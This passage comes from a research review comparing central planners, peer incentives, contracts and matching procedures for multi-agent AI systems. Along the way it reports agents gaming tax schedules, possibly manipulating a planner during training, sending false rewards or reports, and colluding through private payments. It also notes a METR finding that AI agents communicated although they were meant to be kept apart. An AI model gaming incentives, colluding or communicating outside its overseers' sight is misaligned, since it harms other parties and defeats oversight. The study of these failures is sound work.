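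Under the mediation rules, players proposed and voted on a mediator that would act for anyone who delegated to it, without changing any rewards. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate to it and defects if only one does. If one player delegates, the other therefore gets 2 by also delegating and only 1 by staying out and defecting.

The table gives average scores across the four games. A score of 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

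| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, recent actions visible | 0.32 | – |
| Changing partners, longer chain of history visible | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best, while the models themselves didn't learn. Before this selection, contracts led mediation by 0.11, not much more than the reported uncertainty of 0.08 on the mediation score. Afterwards, the lead disappeared. The lead came largely from two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to a good mediator but could follow a contract once it was in force.

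A high average can also come with an unequal split. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under these rules.

Contracts are the closest arrangement in the study to peer incentives, because the players choose and fund the payments. However, a contract requires every player's acceptance, which makes it more like Yamada's stronger scheme than like LIO, and something outside the game has to enforce it. Mediation is central in that one party can act for everyone, but the players design it and can ignore it. Neither arrangement has a planner that sets rewards, so comparing the two doesn't show whether peer incentives or planners reach higher welfare.

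All of these rules can support full cooperation in theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the rules can sustain any outcome that everyone prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, though repeated play and reputation also require a long enough expected future. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium too. Although the rules are equally capable in theory, the models' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80, so a proof that a cooperative equilibrium exists is of little use in predicting how well agents will do in practice.

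### Central matching against free negotiation

Some central institutions assign outcomes instead of changing rewards. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five such institutions with free negotiation in markets of five applicants and five places, such as jobs or schools. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each combination of model, market type, set of preferences and set of rules had 100 trials, for 21,000 in total.

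In free negotiation, applicants and places exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could agree to a match at any time. In the passive version, the experimenters paired them at random each round, while in the active version, each applicant chose which place to approach. In the centralised markets, each applicant submitted a ranking and a fixed procedure made all the matches.

Hoshino and colleagues measured welfare by stability and efficiency. A match is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched and no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they have. They call it efficient if no applicant could do better without another doing worse. In deferred acceptance, the best-known procedure, applicants apply in order of preference, and each place keeps its best applicant so far and rejects the others. This guarantees stability if applicants report their preferences truthfully.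 Random serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in random order, guarantees efficiency but not stability.

With deferred acceptance, at least 86% of matches were stable in every setting. With passive negotiation, at most 60% were stable, and with active negotiation, the share was below 70% in most settings. Random serial dictatorship produced efficient matches at least 99% of the time, while passive negotiation did so at most 46% of the time.

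But active negotiation sometimes did just as well. It produced stable matches in 99% or 100% of trials in three settings, where deferred acceptance had no significant advantage. With GPT-5.2 and one set of preferences, 84% to 93% of its matches were efficient, which equaled or beat two of the central procedures that aim for efficiency. One of those, top trading cycles, fell below 50% in some job markets. A central procedure therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, and in some markets, letting agents choose their own partners removed much of its advantage.

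The central procedures also had an easier task, because they made a match from five submitted rankings and took the places' priorities as given, while in free negotiation both sides had to make decisions over many rounds. Nobody in free negotiation could offer a payment, so the study compares central coordination with talk rather than with peer incentives.

### Fines, contracts and sanctions in a marketplace

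*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, by Ng and Shen (2026), includes conditions closer to both arrangements. Eighteen agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. Each agent could trade with seven to nine neighbours, and could receive goods and then refuse to deliver its own in return. Agents could also send messages and remember how their partners had behaved.

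Ng and Shen tried eight sets of rules for 200 rounds each. They ran the first 50 rounds with only the original agents, then added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders in the last 50 rounds. The table gives the original agents' average utility, added up over the rounds shown.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
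| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choosing one's own neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Central fines | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The condition with central fines is most like a central planner. A regulator watched all the trades, warned agents that broke its rules, then fined them 2, 4 or 6 and finally suspended them for three rounds. The experimenters wrote the rules in advance, so it didn't learn. The regulator made no difference before the cheats arrived, but by the end the original agents were earning about 13% more than with messages alone.

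Peer sanctions are the closest condition to peer penalties. An agent could spend 1 to make another agent lose 3, without the target knowing who did it. This condition came last. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving the punishing to others, but that can't fully explain the result. If nobody had punished anyone, the agents should have earned about as much as they did with messages alone, but they earned 189 instead of 318 even before there were any cheats. Agents may have sanctioned honest traders, or traded less for fear of being sanctioned.

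Contracts also did worse than messages alone, although they did best in CoopEval. In the marketplace, agents had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each deal, with a penalty of 6 for breaking it. They made 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone. They rejected or ignored about 30% of the contracts proposed to them, and broke 21% of those that came due. The CoopEval models agreed on one contract for a whole game, and it changed their payoffs automatically. Coase's assumption of zero transaction costs is much closer to the truth in CoopEval than in the marketplace.

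Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the order of the middle rows could easily change. The gap between fines and sanctions is large enough to take more seriously, but it is between two particular designs. Agents had to give up some of their own utility to punish anyone, but lost none when the regulator fined another agent.

### When each arrangement does better

Peer incentives are most likely to work when only a few agents benefit from cooperation and each gains a lot. The learning experiments mostly test this case. In the ten-agent Escape Room, a single agent at the door could give slightly more than 1 to each of the five agents at the lever and still keep almost 5 of its reward of 10. Two-agent Cleanup has only one beneficiary. A planner has the advantage when no single beneficiary gains enough to provide the incentives alone, but neither LIO nor MetaGrad was tested on such a case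 in Escape Room or two-agent Cleanup.

A joint contract can help a small group of beneficiaries. In CoopEval's public goods game, a player that contributes loses 0.5 and gives each of the other two 0.5, so a beneficiary that reimbursed the contributor alone would only break even. A contract lets the two beneficiaries split the reimbursement. In 94% of the contracts the models proposed, contributing was at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. Such a contract would be much harder to agree on among a hundred players than among three.

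Welfare also depends on whether incentives use up real resources. If they do, they take about 7% of the environment rewards in the five-agent Escape Room when two agents must be at the lever, and 18% when three must be. A planner that can impose penalties may avoid most of this loss, as Baumann's did in the prisoner's dilemma, while LIO agents can only give rewards. A planner that can only redistribute loses some of this advantage, and one that must raise money from the agents also needs the power to collect it.

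How much a planner helps depends on its objective. The marketplace regulator could penalise agents that produced too little or completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, as well as those that cheated, so an honest agent with a good reason to stay out of the market risked a fine. Its rules led to the most equal incomes of any condition, but agents earned 17% less than with mediation. Someone has to decide whether the greater equality justifies the lower income. The matching markets require a similar choice, since deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship serve different goals. Peers don't need to agree on a definition of welfare, because each agent pays only for what helps it.

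Turnover harms peer incentives more than it harms a central planner. In CoopEval, the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.32 or less when players met a new partner in each round, even though they could see how that partner had behaved before. LIO agents have to learn which rewards work on the agents around them, and Altmann and colleagues point out that this requires sufficient experience and time. A newcomer that can't give rewards may also be exploited, as the ordinary learner was when it played the prisoner's dilemma against a LIO agent.

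A planner can apply the same incentives to a new agent as soon as it joins, but only if those incentives don't depend on who the agents are. MetaGrad has to obtain or model the policy of each new agent. Guresti and colleagues' test with new agents showed that their planner avoids this problem.

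## Who can exploit the incentives?

Some participants can do badly even when the total score is high. Under a central planner, an agent may follow the rules in a way that defeats their purpose, or the planner may pursue an objective that harms the agents it governs. With peer incentives, one agent may get another to do demanding work for too little in return.

### Shifting income between tax years

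Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can't hide income, so they can't evade tax. But Zheng and colleagues found that high earners learned to move income into brackets with lower rates by earning much more in some years than in others, which the researchers call tax gaming. A year's income is the change in an agent's coins, so a builder could do this by buying materials late in one year and building houses early in the next.

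Suppose the tax rate is 0% on the first 40 coins of a year's income, 50% on income between 40 and 160, and 10% on anything above 160. An agent earns 320 coins over two years.

| Income in each year | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160, then 160 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 0, then 320 | 0 | 76 | 76 |

By earning everything in one year, the agent goes through the 50% bracket once instead of twice. This saves it 60, but it pays 16 on the income above 160, so its tax falls by 44. If four agents share the revenue equally, each agent's rebate falls by 11, so the agent gains 33 overall and the other three lose 11 each.

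A progressive schedule, in which rates only rise with income, removes the gain. If the top two rates in the example swap places, the steady earner pays 24 over two years and the agent that earns 320 in one year pays 92. In general, if $T$ is the tax on a year's income, a progressive schedule satisfies

$$T(a) + T(b) \ge 2\,T\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right),$$

so uneven incomes $a$ and $b$ never cost less in tax than the same total earned evenly.

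With four agents, the learned schedule's rates fell for income above 160 coins, so agents could game it. Incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64% more common than under the other schedules. Some of that may be gaming, but low rates also encourage agents to earn more without gaming. Zheng and colleagues saw no gaming under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. Households also learned to avoid tax in *TaxAI* (2023), so the behaviour isn't unique to Gather-Trade-Build.

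The learned planner still beat its baselines, probably because it trained with agents that were free to game the tax. A planner that took incomes as fixed would have expected 120 in the example and collected 76. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a learned planner that could only choose rising rates, so their results don't show that gaming was harmless.

Agents might also manipulate the planner while it is learning. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) points out that participants who know their behaviour will train a mechanism may try to influence the result. In Escape Room, for example, an agent offered 1.1 to pull the lever could refuse until MetaGrad offered its maximum of 2. The agent would forgo 0.1 with each refusal, then gain an extra 0.9 in each later episode. Ordinary policy gradient agents don't plan this way, so experiments with them provide little evidence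 of how well a planner would cope with agents that do.

### When the planner has the wrong objective

A planner sets incentives for everyone, so a mistake in its objective affects everyone. MetaGrad's early tax policy, which raised measured welfare just before output collapsed, harmed its economy by accident. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could also deliberately use a larger future version of their system to make incomes less equal, and then disguise this as the AI's own recommendation. They add that training data that under-represents some communities or workers could bias the recommended taxes.

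Suppose four agents earn 20, 30, 50 and 100 coins and pay 45.2 in tax between them, as in the earlier example. A captured planner could give all the revenue to the richest agent, which would end up with 118.4. The others would be left with 16.9, 24.9 and 39.8. Total income would still be 200, so a check on the total wouldn't reveal the change. Hua and colleagues' planner could do this because it chooses each agent's share of the revenue. A selfish LIO agent can only offer incentives of its own, and other agents can offer competing ones.

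The AI Economist's planner has less power to favour one agent. It must apply the same rates to everyone and return the revenue in equal shares. Because every marginal rate is between 0% and 100%, an agent with a higher income never owes less tax than one with a lower income. The poorest agent therefore pays no more than the average tax, so its rebate is at least as large as its tax. A captured planner couldn't directly transfer coins from the poorest agent to the richest, but it could set rates so high that agents stopped working. It could also hurt gatherers by taxing the builders that buy from them.

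An objective can also be wrong for some agents even if a majority chose it. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which four people repeatedly decided how much to pay into a common fund. One had 10 coins per round, and the other three often had fewer. An AI planner trained to win a majority vote divided the fund after a multiplier had increased it.

The three poorer players could outvote the richer one, but an equal division gave the richer player little reason to contribute, and the fund tended to collapse. The planner learned to reward players who contributed a large share of what they had and to withhold money from those who contributed a small share. Its policy won more votes than the researchers' own rules or the policies of human players acting as planners.

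The richer player had some protection here because the others needed its contributions. That protection wouldn't extend to a minority with nothing useful to withhold, such as the worker that the other two kept outvoting in Karten and colleagues' elections.

### Defences under a central planner

Tax rates that rise with income are the best-supported defence against income shifting, because shifting can't reduce an agent's total tax under them and no gaming appeared under the US schedule. But they might reduce welfare somewhat, since the learned schedule that scored best didn't have them. Taxing average income over several years would also remove the gain from shifting. In the example, an agent would owe 120 over two years whether it earned 160 twice or 320 once.

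Another approach is to search for loopholes before a policy takes effect. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) proposes simulating potentially non-compliant behaviour to guide tax policy. The AI Economist offers some support for this, because its agents learned to shift income without being instructed to. However, such an audit can only find tricks that the simulation allows, so more training in Gather-Trade-Build would not reveal how agents might conceal income.

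Another useful audit is to freeze the incentives and train new agents under them, as Guresti and colleagues did with IQ-Flow. This can reveal problems that appear only after agents have had time to adapt. A stronger version would train an agent specifically to disrupt the scheme. Tacchetti and colleagues think such an agent might well succeed against current learned mechanisms.

These audits assume that the objective is right. Zheng and colleagues recommend inspectable code, full transparency, and published documentation of each trained tax model and its data to guard against a captured planner. These measures would help outsiders find a biased objective, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether they do. Publishing a neural network's code also doesn't explain why the network produced a particular tax rate.

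The evidence for limiting what the planner can do is somewhat better. In the common-fund experiment, the researchers gave the planner no memory, which made its policy easier to describe and display to players. The planner still won more votes than the alternatives, so a planner can be useful even when its powers are restricted.

Agents that learn from the planner's rewards have few defences of their own. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers agents that learn from recorded data in which a central controller can alter all their rewards for its own purposes. According to the paper, no defence was known for that setting.

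### A LIO agent and an ordinary learner

An agent can exploit a peer without having power over everyone. In their 2020 study, Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy gradient learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs matched those in the LIO proof, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The ordinary learner could receive incentives but not give them. It learned to cooperate, while the LIO agent, which had no incentive to cooperate, defected. Their joint reward was near −3, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them −2 in total.

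Whether this is exploitation depends on the incentive the LIO agent gives. The table shows each agent's net reward per round if that incentive comes out of the LIO agent's own reward.

| Payment for cooperating | Ordinary learner | LIO agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |

Two ordinary learners would end up defecting and get −2 each. If the LIO agent pays the cooperator less than 1, the cooperator does worse than that, so the LIO agent is exploiting it. If the payment is between 1 and 2, both agents do better than under mutual defection. This is a paid division of labour, but an inefficient one, because both would do better still if they both cooperated. In Escape Room, by contrast, someone has to pull the lever, so paying an agent to do it is productive.

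The joint environment reward is −3 in every row, so we can't tell from it which case occurred. Giving incentives also didn't reduce the giver's reward in the experiment, so the LIO agent could give the maximum incentive of 3 and still keep its reward of 0. With that incentive, the ordinary learner would have ended up with 0, which is better than mutual cooperation. The lower joint reward is therefore evidence of inefficiency, but not necessarily of exploitation.

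An asymmetric version of Escape Room gives clearer evidence. Only the ordinary learner could pull the lever, at a loss of 1, and only the LIO agent could leave by the door and collect 10. Their combined reward came close to the maximum of 9. But the ordinary learner's average reward, including incentives, was between −1 and 0, which is less than the 0 it could have had by staying where it was.

Yang and colleagues explain that the payments didn't have to stay above 1 throughout training. Once the learner was used to pulling the lever, it explored less and less, so it might not discover that staying put had become the better choice. This couldn't be seen from the group's welfare, which was almost at its maximum.

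### Measuring exploitation

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, proposed a way to measure this. If $G^{\text{alone}}$ is the return an agent gets when all agents learn independently, and $G^{\text{inc}}$ is its return with incentives included, its exploitation is

$$e = \max\left(0,\; G^{\text{alone}} - G^{\text{inc}}\right).$$

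The measure depends on how well agents do when they learn independently. In the usual two-agent Escape Room, independent learners both go to the closed door and get −1 each. An agent that pulls the lever without receiving an incentive also gets −1, so its measured exploitation would be zero, even though it could have stayed at the start and lost nothing.

Chelărescu therefore cut the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners then stayed at the start and got 0. Two LIO agents trained in the same game learned to cooperate, but one took the whole reward at the door while the other kept pulling the lever after it stopped receiving incentives.

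As a remedy, he proposed an extra action that let an agent reject incoming incentives. The sender still lost whatever it had tried to give. The extra action prevented exploitation but also ended cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start.

The modified game was a hard test for this remedy. Pulling the lever reduces an agent's reward by 1 and the door yields 1.1, so only incentives between 1 and 1.1 leave both agents better off. With the original reward of 10, the range would be 1 to 10. Learning when to refuse is also difficult. LIO's incentives are never negative, so rejecting one can't raise an agent's reward in the current episode. Any benefit comes later, if the giver responds with a better offer. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this kind of delay poorly, as it did with the "give reward" action. Chelărescu suggests that recipients could instead calculate how accepting an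 incentive would affect their future learning.

The agent giving incentives can also end up worse off. In Chelărescu's Cleanup experiment, the apple picker paid the cleaner so much that the picker ended up with about −60 and the cleaner with about +100. Independent learners got about +5 each, so the picker's exploitation, measured as its shortfall from that baseline, was 65. When the picker tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating.

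The training settings may explain much of this excessive giving. Chelărescu kept LIO's default settings, which include only a tiny penalty for giving in Cleanup. The picker would then have learned as if giving barely reduced its reward, although its final score fell by the full amount. Letting recipients reject incentives wouldn't help with this.

### False rewards and false reports

LIO agents also have no way to check the rewards they receive. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested what one dishonest agent could do in a simulation of small robots, with ten runs per game. In Escape Room, the agent sent the others a reward of 50 whatever they did, which was more than they could earn from the game. After about 1,800 episodes of exploration, the success rate fell sharply.

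Nikkhoo and colleagues attribute the failure to the false reward, which outweighed all the others and left the agents with no reason to change their behaviour. The rules of the game probably made the problem worse. An episode ends when somebody escapes, so agents that receive a reward of 50 at every step have a reason to stay inside.

In another test, the dishonest agent ignored all incoming incentives but still sent its own, and it consistently got more reward than the other agents. In Escape Room, this even helped the group, because one agent was clearly not going to pull the lever. The two-agent game took 12,500 episodes to solve instead of 20,000. The right to refuse incentives can therefore help an agent exploit others as well as protect itself, because an agent that ignores incentives can't be induced to take the less rewarding role.

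DRIVE is open to a different kind of dishonesty, because its transfers depend on each agent's report of its own average reward and nothing in the exchange verifies that report. Suppose two agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and get −1 each, but one falsely reports an average of −3. When the honest agent sends its reward, the liar replies with $-3 - (-1) = -2$. The rule that penalises defectors then leaves the honest cooperator with −3 and the liar with +1.

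### Defences between peers

A cap on incentives would block a reward of 50, but LIO's usual cap of 2 might still be too high. An agent that received 2 per step for doing nothing would collect 10 over a five-step episode. If it pulled the lever at once and somebody escaped, it would get only 2 − 1 = 1. Deducting incentives from the sender's own reward would be a stronger deterrent, because the sender would then lose 10 per recipient in this attack, but it wouldn't deter an agent that only wanted to cause damage.

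Continued exploration would address the problem in the asymmetric Escape Room more directly, since an agent that sometimes stays put can discover that pulling the lever is no longer worthwhile. Yang and colleagues also think enough exploration can keep incentives accurate, at the risk that agents sometimes abandon useful behaviour. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest exploration that doesn't depend on the incentive system, or a central unit to manage exchanges, but they tested neither. A central unit would also bring back the danger of a captured planner.

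A fairness constraint could require givers to compensate recipients for what they lose by cooperating. In Escape Room, that loss is clearly 1. In Cleanup, somebody would have to estimate how many apples the cleaner would have picked instead of cleaning, and the cleaner would have a reason to exaggerate. Chelărescu's measure isn't a safe substitute, because under it, agents that do very badly alone would seem to deserve almost nothing.

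More selective recipients might also help. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent could decide which incentives to accept by judging the giver's behaviour. This would matter most in mixed groups, but most studies of peer rewards use identical or very similar agents, as Chelărescu (2021) notes in *Deception in Social Learning*.

Binding contracts prevent the giver from stopping payment once the recipient has formed a habit and is still doing the work. They can still produce unequal results, as they did in CoopEval, where GPT-4o got much less than Gemini. But even GPT-4o did better on average than it would have if everyone had defected.

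## Can agents collude?

A group of agents may be able to exploit an incentive scheme that no single agent can. Agents collude when they coordinate to gain at the expense of other agents or the scheme's purpose. Letting agents pay one another makes both collusion and cooperation easier, and the payments look the same in both cases because one agent pays another to do something it otherwise wouldn't, and both end up better off.

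Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on whose welfare is included. When Jackson and Wilkie's two firms use side payments to hold the monopoly price, only their customers would object. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines collusion as AI agents cooperating "in an undesired manner", but does not specify who must find it undesirable.

### Payments between no-regret learners

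In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) study what happens when users let their learning agents pay one another. Each user first chooses a payment policy, which sets how much its agent will pay every other agent for each combination of actions. The agents then play the same game for a very large number of rounds while the policies stay fixed. The agents are no-regret learners, which means that in the long run they do at least as well as they would have by always playing their best fixed action. Every payment comes out of the paying agent's own reward, so the payments are budget-balanced.

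In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, such learners defect and get 1 each if nobody pays. Suppose one user promises the other's agent 1.01 for cooperating. The agent learns to cooperate because the payment exceeds what it loses by cooperating. The payer's own agent still does better by defecting, so the payer ends up with 4 − 1.01 = 2.99 and the other user with 1.01.

Both users gain, and their total rises from 2 to 4, but mutual cooperation would have given them a total of 6. The payer could have achieved mutual cooperation by also promising a large payment whenever its own agent defected. The payer would then have kept only 3 − 1.01 = 1.99, so a selfish user prefers the less efficient outcome.

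To make the outcome an equilibrium, the payer also promises to pay the maximum allowed if its own agent cooperates. Its agent then learns never to cooperate, so this promise costs almost nothing, and the other user can't profitably pay the agent to change its behaviour. Jackson and Wilkie warned about this kind of rewriting. A second equilibrium has the roles reversed.

Kolumbus and colleagues describe only these two lopsided equilibria. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is also an approximate equilibrium. If each user promises 1.01 for the other agent's cooperation, both get 3, and a user who switched to the lopsided policy would get 2.99. As in Jackson and Wilkie's model, this no longer holds if a lone defector gets noticeably more than 4.

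Kolumbus and colleagues prove that, with two users, every equilibrium leaves both at least as well off as they would be without payments. A user who was worse off could refund everything their agent received and make no other payments. To do this, the user must know what the other has promised, so the argument doesn't cover equilibria in which users randomise over policies. It also fails with three or more users, because two of them may make a deal that harms a third.

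### An auction with values of 1 and 0.8

When bidders in an auction collude, the seller is not part of the agreement. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two agents repeatedly bid for identical items, each worth 1 to the first agent and 0.8 to the second. If both bid their true values, the first agent wins each item and pays 0.8.

Now suppose the first user promises the rival's agent 0.05 whenever that agent bids zero and the first user's agent bids 1. The rival's agent could win only by bidding more than 1 for an item worth 0.8 to it. A losing bid above zero earns it nothing and a bid of zero earns it 0.05, so it learns to bid zero, and the winner pays the seller nothing.

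The rival might instead want to pay the first agent to bid low. To prevent this, the first user promises a large payment (more than 4 in this example) if its own agent bids anything other than 1. The agent learns to bid 1 nearly every time, so its user rarely has to pay.

The same strategy doesn't work in a first-price auction because the winner pays its own bid, so bidding 1 would leave the first agent with no gain. The first user does best by paying the rival's agent 0.4, half of the rival's value, whenever it bids zero. Both agents then spread their bids between 0 and 0.4. The table shows the results of Kolumbus and colleagues' formulas for these values.

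| | First bidder | Second bidder | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments, price of 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Second-price, 0.05 for bidding zero | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| First-price, 0.4 for bidding zero | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.94 |

If welfare includes only the bidders, the second-price deal raises it from 0.2 to 1. If it also includes the seller, welfare doesn't change, because the deal only moves money from the seller to the bidders. The first-price deal lowers total welfare slightly, because the second bidder now wins about 29% of the auctions even though it values the item less.

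For second-price auctions with any number of bidders, Kolumbus and colleagues prove that some approximate equilibrium leaves the seller with vanishing revenue, but not that every equilibrium does. For first-price auctions with two bidders, they prove that every equilibrium makes both bidders better off and the seller worse off, provided the learners rarely choose an action with a clearly worse record than another. In simulations of 100,000 first-price auctions, the agents' bids closely matched the predictions.

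The first row of the table also makes the second-price auction look slightly better than it is, because the price no-regret bidders face there tends to be lower than the truthful price, even without payments.

The users in this model know everyone's values, choose their policies once, and make binding promises. Kolumbus and colleagues show that users would gain from such policies, but they don't show that agents would discover them. They do point to something similar that already happens on blockchains, where trading bots pay to have their transactions executed first, which lets them profit from price differences and sometimes manipulate prices.

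### Joint reports and private transfers

A planner has the same problem as the seller if agents can coordinate without its knowledge. In the river example with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, A and B, who value cleaning the north at 5 and 4, pay 2 and 1 if they report honestly. If both report 13, neither report alone changes the choice, so neither agent pays anything. The north would be cleaned even if C valued the south at 12, and total welfare would then be 9 instead of 12.

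Private transfers can also undo a fine or a subsidy. Suppose an agent gains 1 by dumping waste, its partner also gains 1, and a third agent loses 5. A fine of 1.5 would deter the first agent if it acted alone. But the partner can pay it 0.75 to dump anyway, which leaves each of them 0.25 better off after the fine. A reward of 1.5 for not dumping would fail in the same way. To deter the pair, the fine must exceed their joint gain of 2. Pigou's tax of 5 would do so, but a planner that looks for the smallest effective incentive, as MetaGrad did in Escape Room, leaves little margin against such a deal.

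Income tax has a similar weakness. Progressive rates stop a single agent from gaining by shifting income between years, but two agents can gain by shifting income between themselves. Under the example schedule with rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, agents that earn 20 and 100 coins pay 29.9 in total. If the richer one makes 40 coins appear as the poorer one's income and privately gets them back, both report 60 and pay 26.4 in total. Their lower tax also reduces everyone's rebate, so the pair gains 1.75 coins overall and the other two agents lose that amount between them. The reported incomes also look more equal to the planner than the real ones are.

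A flat rate would remove the gain from this trick, since the total tax wouldn't depend on who reports the income. Hagen (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a buyer of identical units from several agents with unknown costs. If the agents can exchange money and units among themselves, the buyer must offer a fixed price per unit to be safe from collusion. In both cases, the planner can no longer treat large and small amounts differently.

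### Collusion-proof mechanisms

Standard theory assumes that agents can't enforce agreements among themselves, or that the planner can prevent them at no cost. Laffont and Martimort (1997) dropped this assumption in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*. Their follow-up, *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (1998), works out how much a planner loses to collusion when it taxes two agents to help pay for a public good.

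Each agent has either a high or a low value for a unit of the good, and the planner knows only how likely each combination is. It wants to maximise the agents' total utility, but any cost their taxes don't cover must be met by taxes elsewhere, which do some economic damage. The planner therefore prefers to leave the agents no more surplus than they need to take part.

Suppose each of two agents values a unit at 3 or 2, $x$ units cost $x^2/2$, and each coin raised elsewhere costs society 1.25. Both values are high 20% of the time, both are low 40%, and they differ the remaining 40%. The best amounts are 6 units when both values are high, 5 when they differ and 4 when both are low.

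If the agents don't collude, the planner can provide these amounts and leave them no surplus on average. The agents' values are correlated, so one agent's report is evidence about the other's value, and the planner can use it to reward or punish the other agent. Under one such set of taxes, an honest high-value agent loses 16 if the other agent also has a high value and gains 16 if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, so the agent averages zero, and it can't do better by lying alone. But if two high-value agents both claim to have low values, each gains 13 instead of losing 16.

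Laffont and Martimort model collusion through a third party that offers the agents a side contract specifying what to report and what to pay each other. The third party wants to maximise the agents' total utility but doesn't know their values, which the agents can't prove. If either agent refuses, both deal with the planner separately. If both accept, the third party enforces the contract, even though no court would. Laffont and Martimort treat this as a simplified version of repeated dealings between the agents, and as the most that a coalition could achieve.

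They prove that the planner loses nothing by considering only schemes that give the third party no reason to change the agents' reports. Honesty must then be best for the coalition as well as for each agent. For example, two high-value agents must not gain in total by claiming that one of them has a low value. If $\theta_H$ is the high value, $x$ the amount provided and $t$ an agent's tax, with the agent's own report written first, this requires

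$$2\theta_H x_{HH} - 2t_{HH} \;\ge\; 2\theta_H x_{HL} - t_{HL} - t_{LH}.$$

Constraints like this rule out the large punishments. By Laffont and Martimort's formulas, the planner in the example would still provide 6 units when both values are high, but 4.82 instead of 5 when they differ and 3.78 instead of 4 when both are low. A high-value agent would keep an average surplus of about 4.3. Welfare would fall by about 6%, almost entirely because the planner would have to use more damaging taxes to replace those it could no longer collect from the agents.

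If the values are independent, preventing collusion leaves the planner no worse off, a result that Che and Kim also highlight. One agent's report contains no information about the other's value, so the planner couldn't use the punishments even if the agents couldn't collude. It would still have to provide less than the efficient amount and leave high-value agents with some surplus. Collusion also does little damage when the values almost always match. The planner can then refuse to provide the good when the reports differ. Honest agents' reports rarely differ, so the planner rarely has to refuse, but the rule makes it harder for the agents to agree on a side contract.

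The correlated case is probably more relevant to learning agents, because many of the same events affect agents that share an environment. An enforceable side contract is also more plausible between programs that can pay each other automatically. However, the planner must know the probability of each combination of values, and the analysis covers only two agents.

### Experiments with learning agents

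The main planner experiments didn't give agents a private channel. Agents can't pay one another in Baumann and colleagues' games or the MetaGrad study, and in Zheng and colleagues' economy they can trade only in view of the planner. So nobody knows how much of these planners' gains would survive secret deals between agents. Outside such simulations, a planner can't assume that agents are isolated. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that AI agents were communicating even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

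Some learning agents reach collusive outcomes without communicating. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that algorithms operating batteries quickly made seemingly collusive decisions, which they attribute more to poor exploration than to sophisticated strategy. Bidders in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) also learned to keep prices above the competitive level, particularly when limits on the electricity network were binding. But according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), some families of algorithms provably reach the competitive outcome, while others tended towards higher prices in experiments.

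*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing a learned planner against collusion. The planner is an online shop that chooses which sellers to display and aims to maximize consumer surplus, which is buyers' benefit minus what they pay. Two sellers set prices by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price brings. The shop sets a maximum price and hides any seller who charges more. In each training episode, the sellers have 50,000 steps to adapt to the shop's rule before the shop receives any reward.

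Over ten runs, the shop learned rules that brought consumer surplus close to its maximum, with both sellers on display at the lowest prices. These rules clearly outperformed hand-written ones that displayed only one seller. When the shop instead learned from its reward at every step, without waiting for the sellers to adapt, it did no better than the best hand-written rule. The ordinary planner in Escape Room failed because of the same difficulty with delayed effects. Unlike MetaGrad, the shop didn't need access to the sellers' internal learning data.

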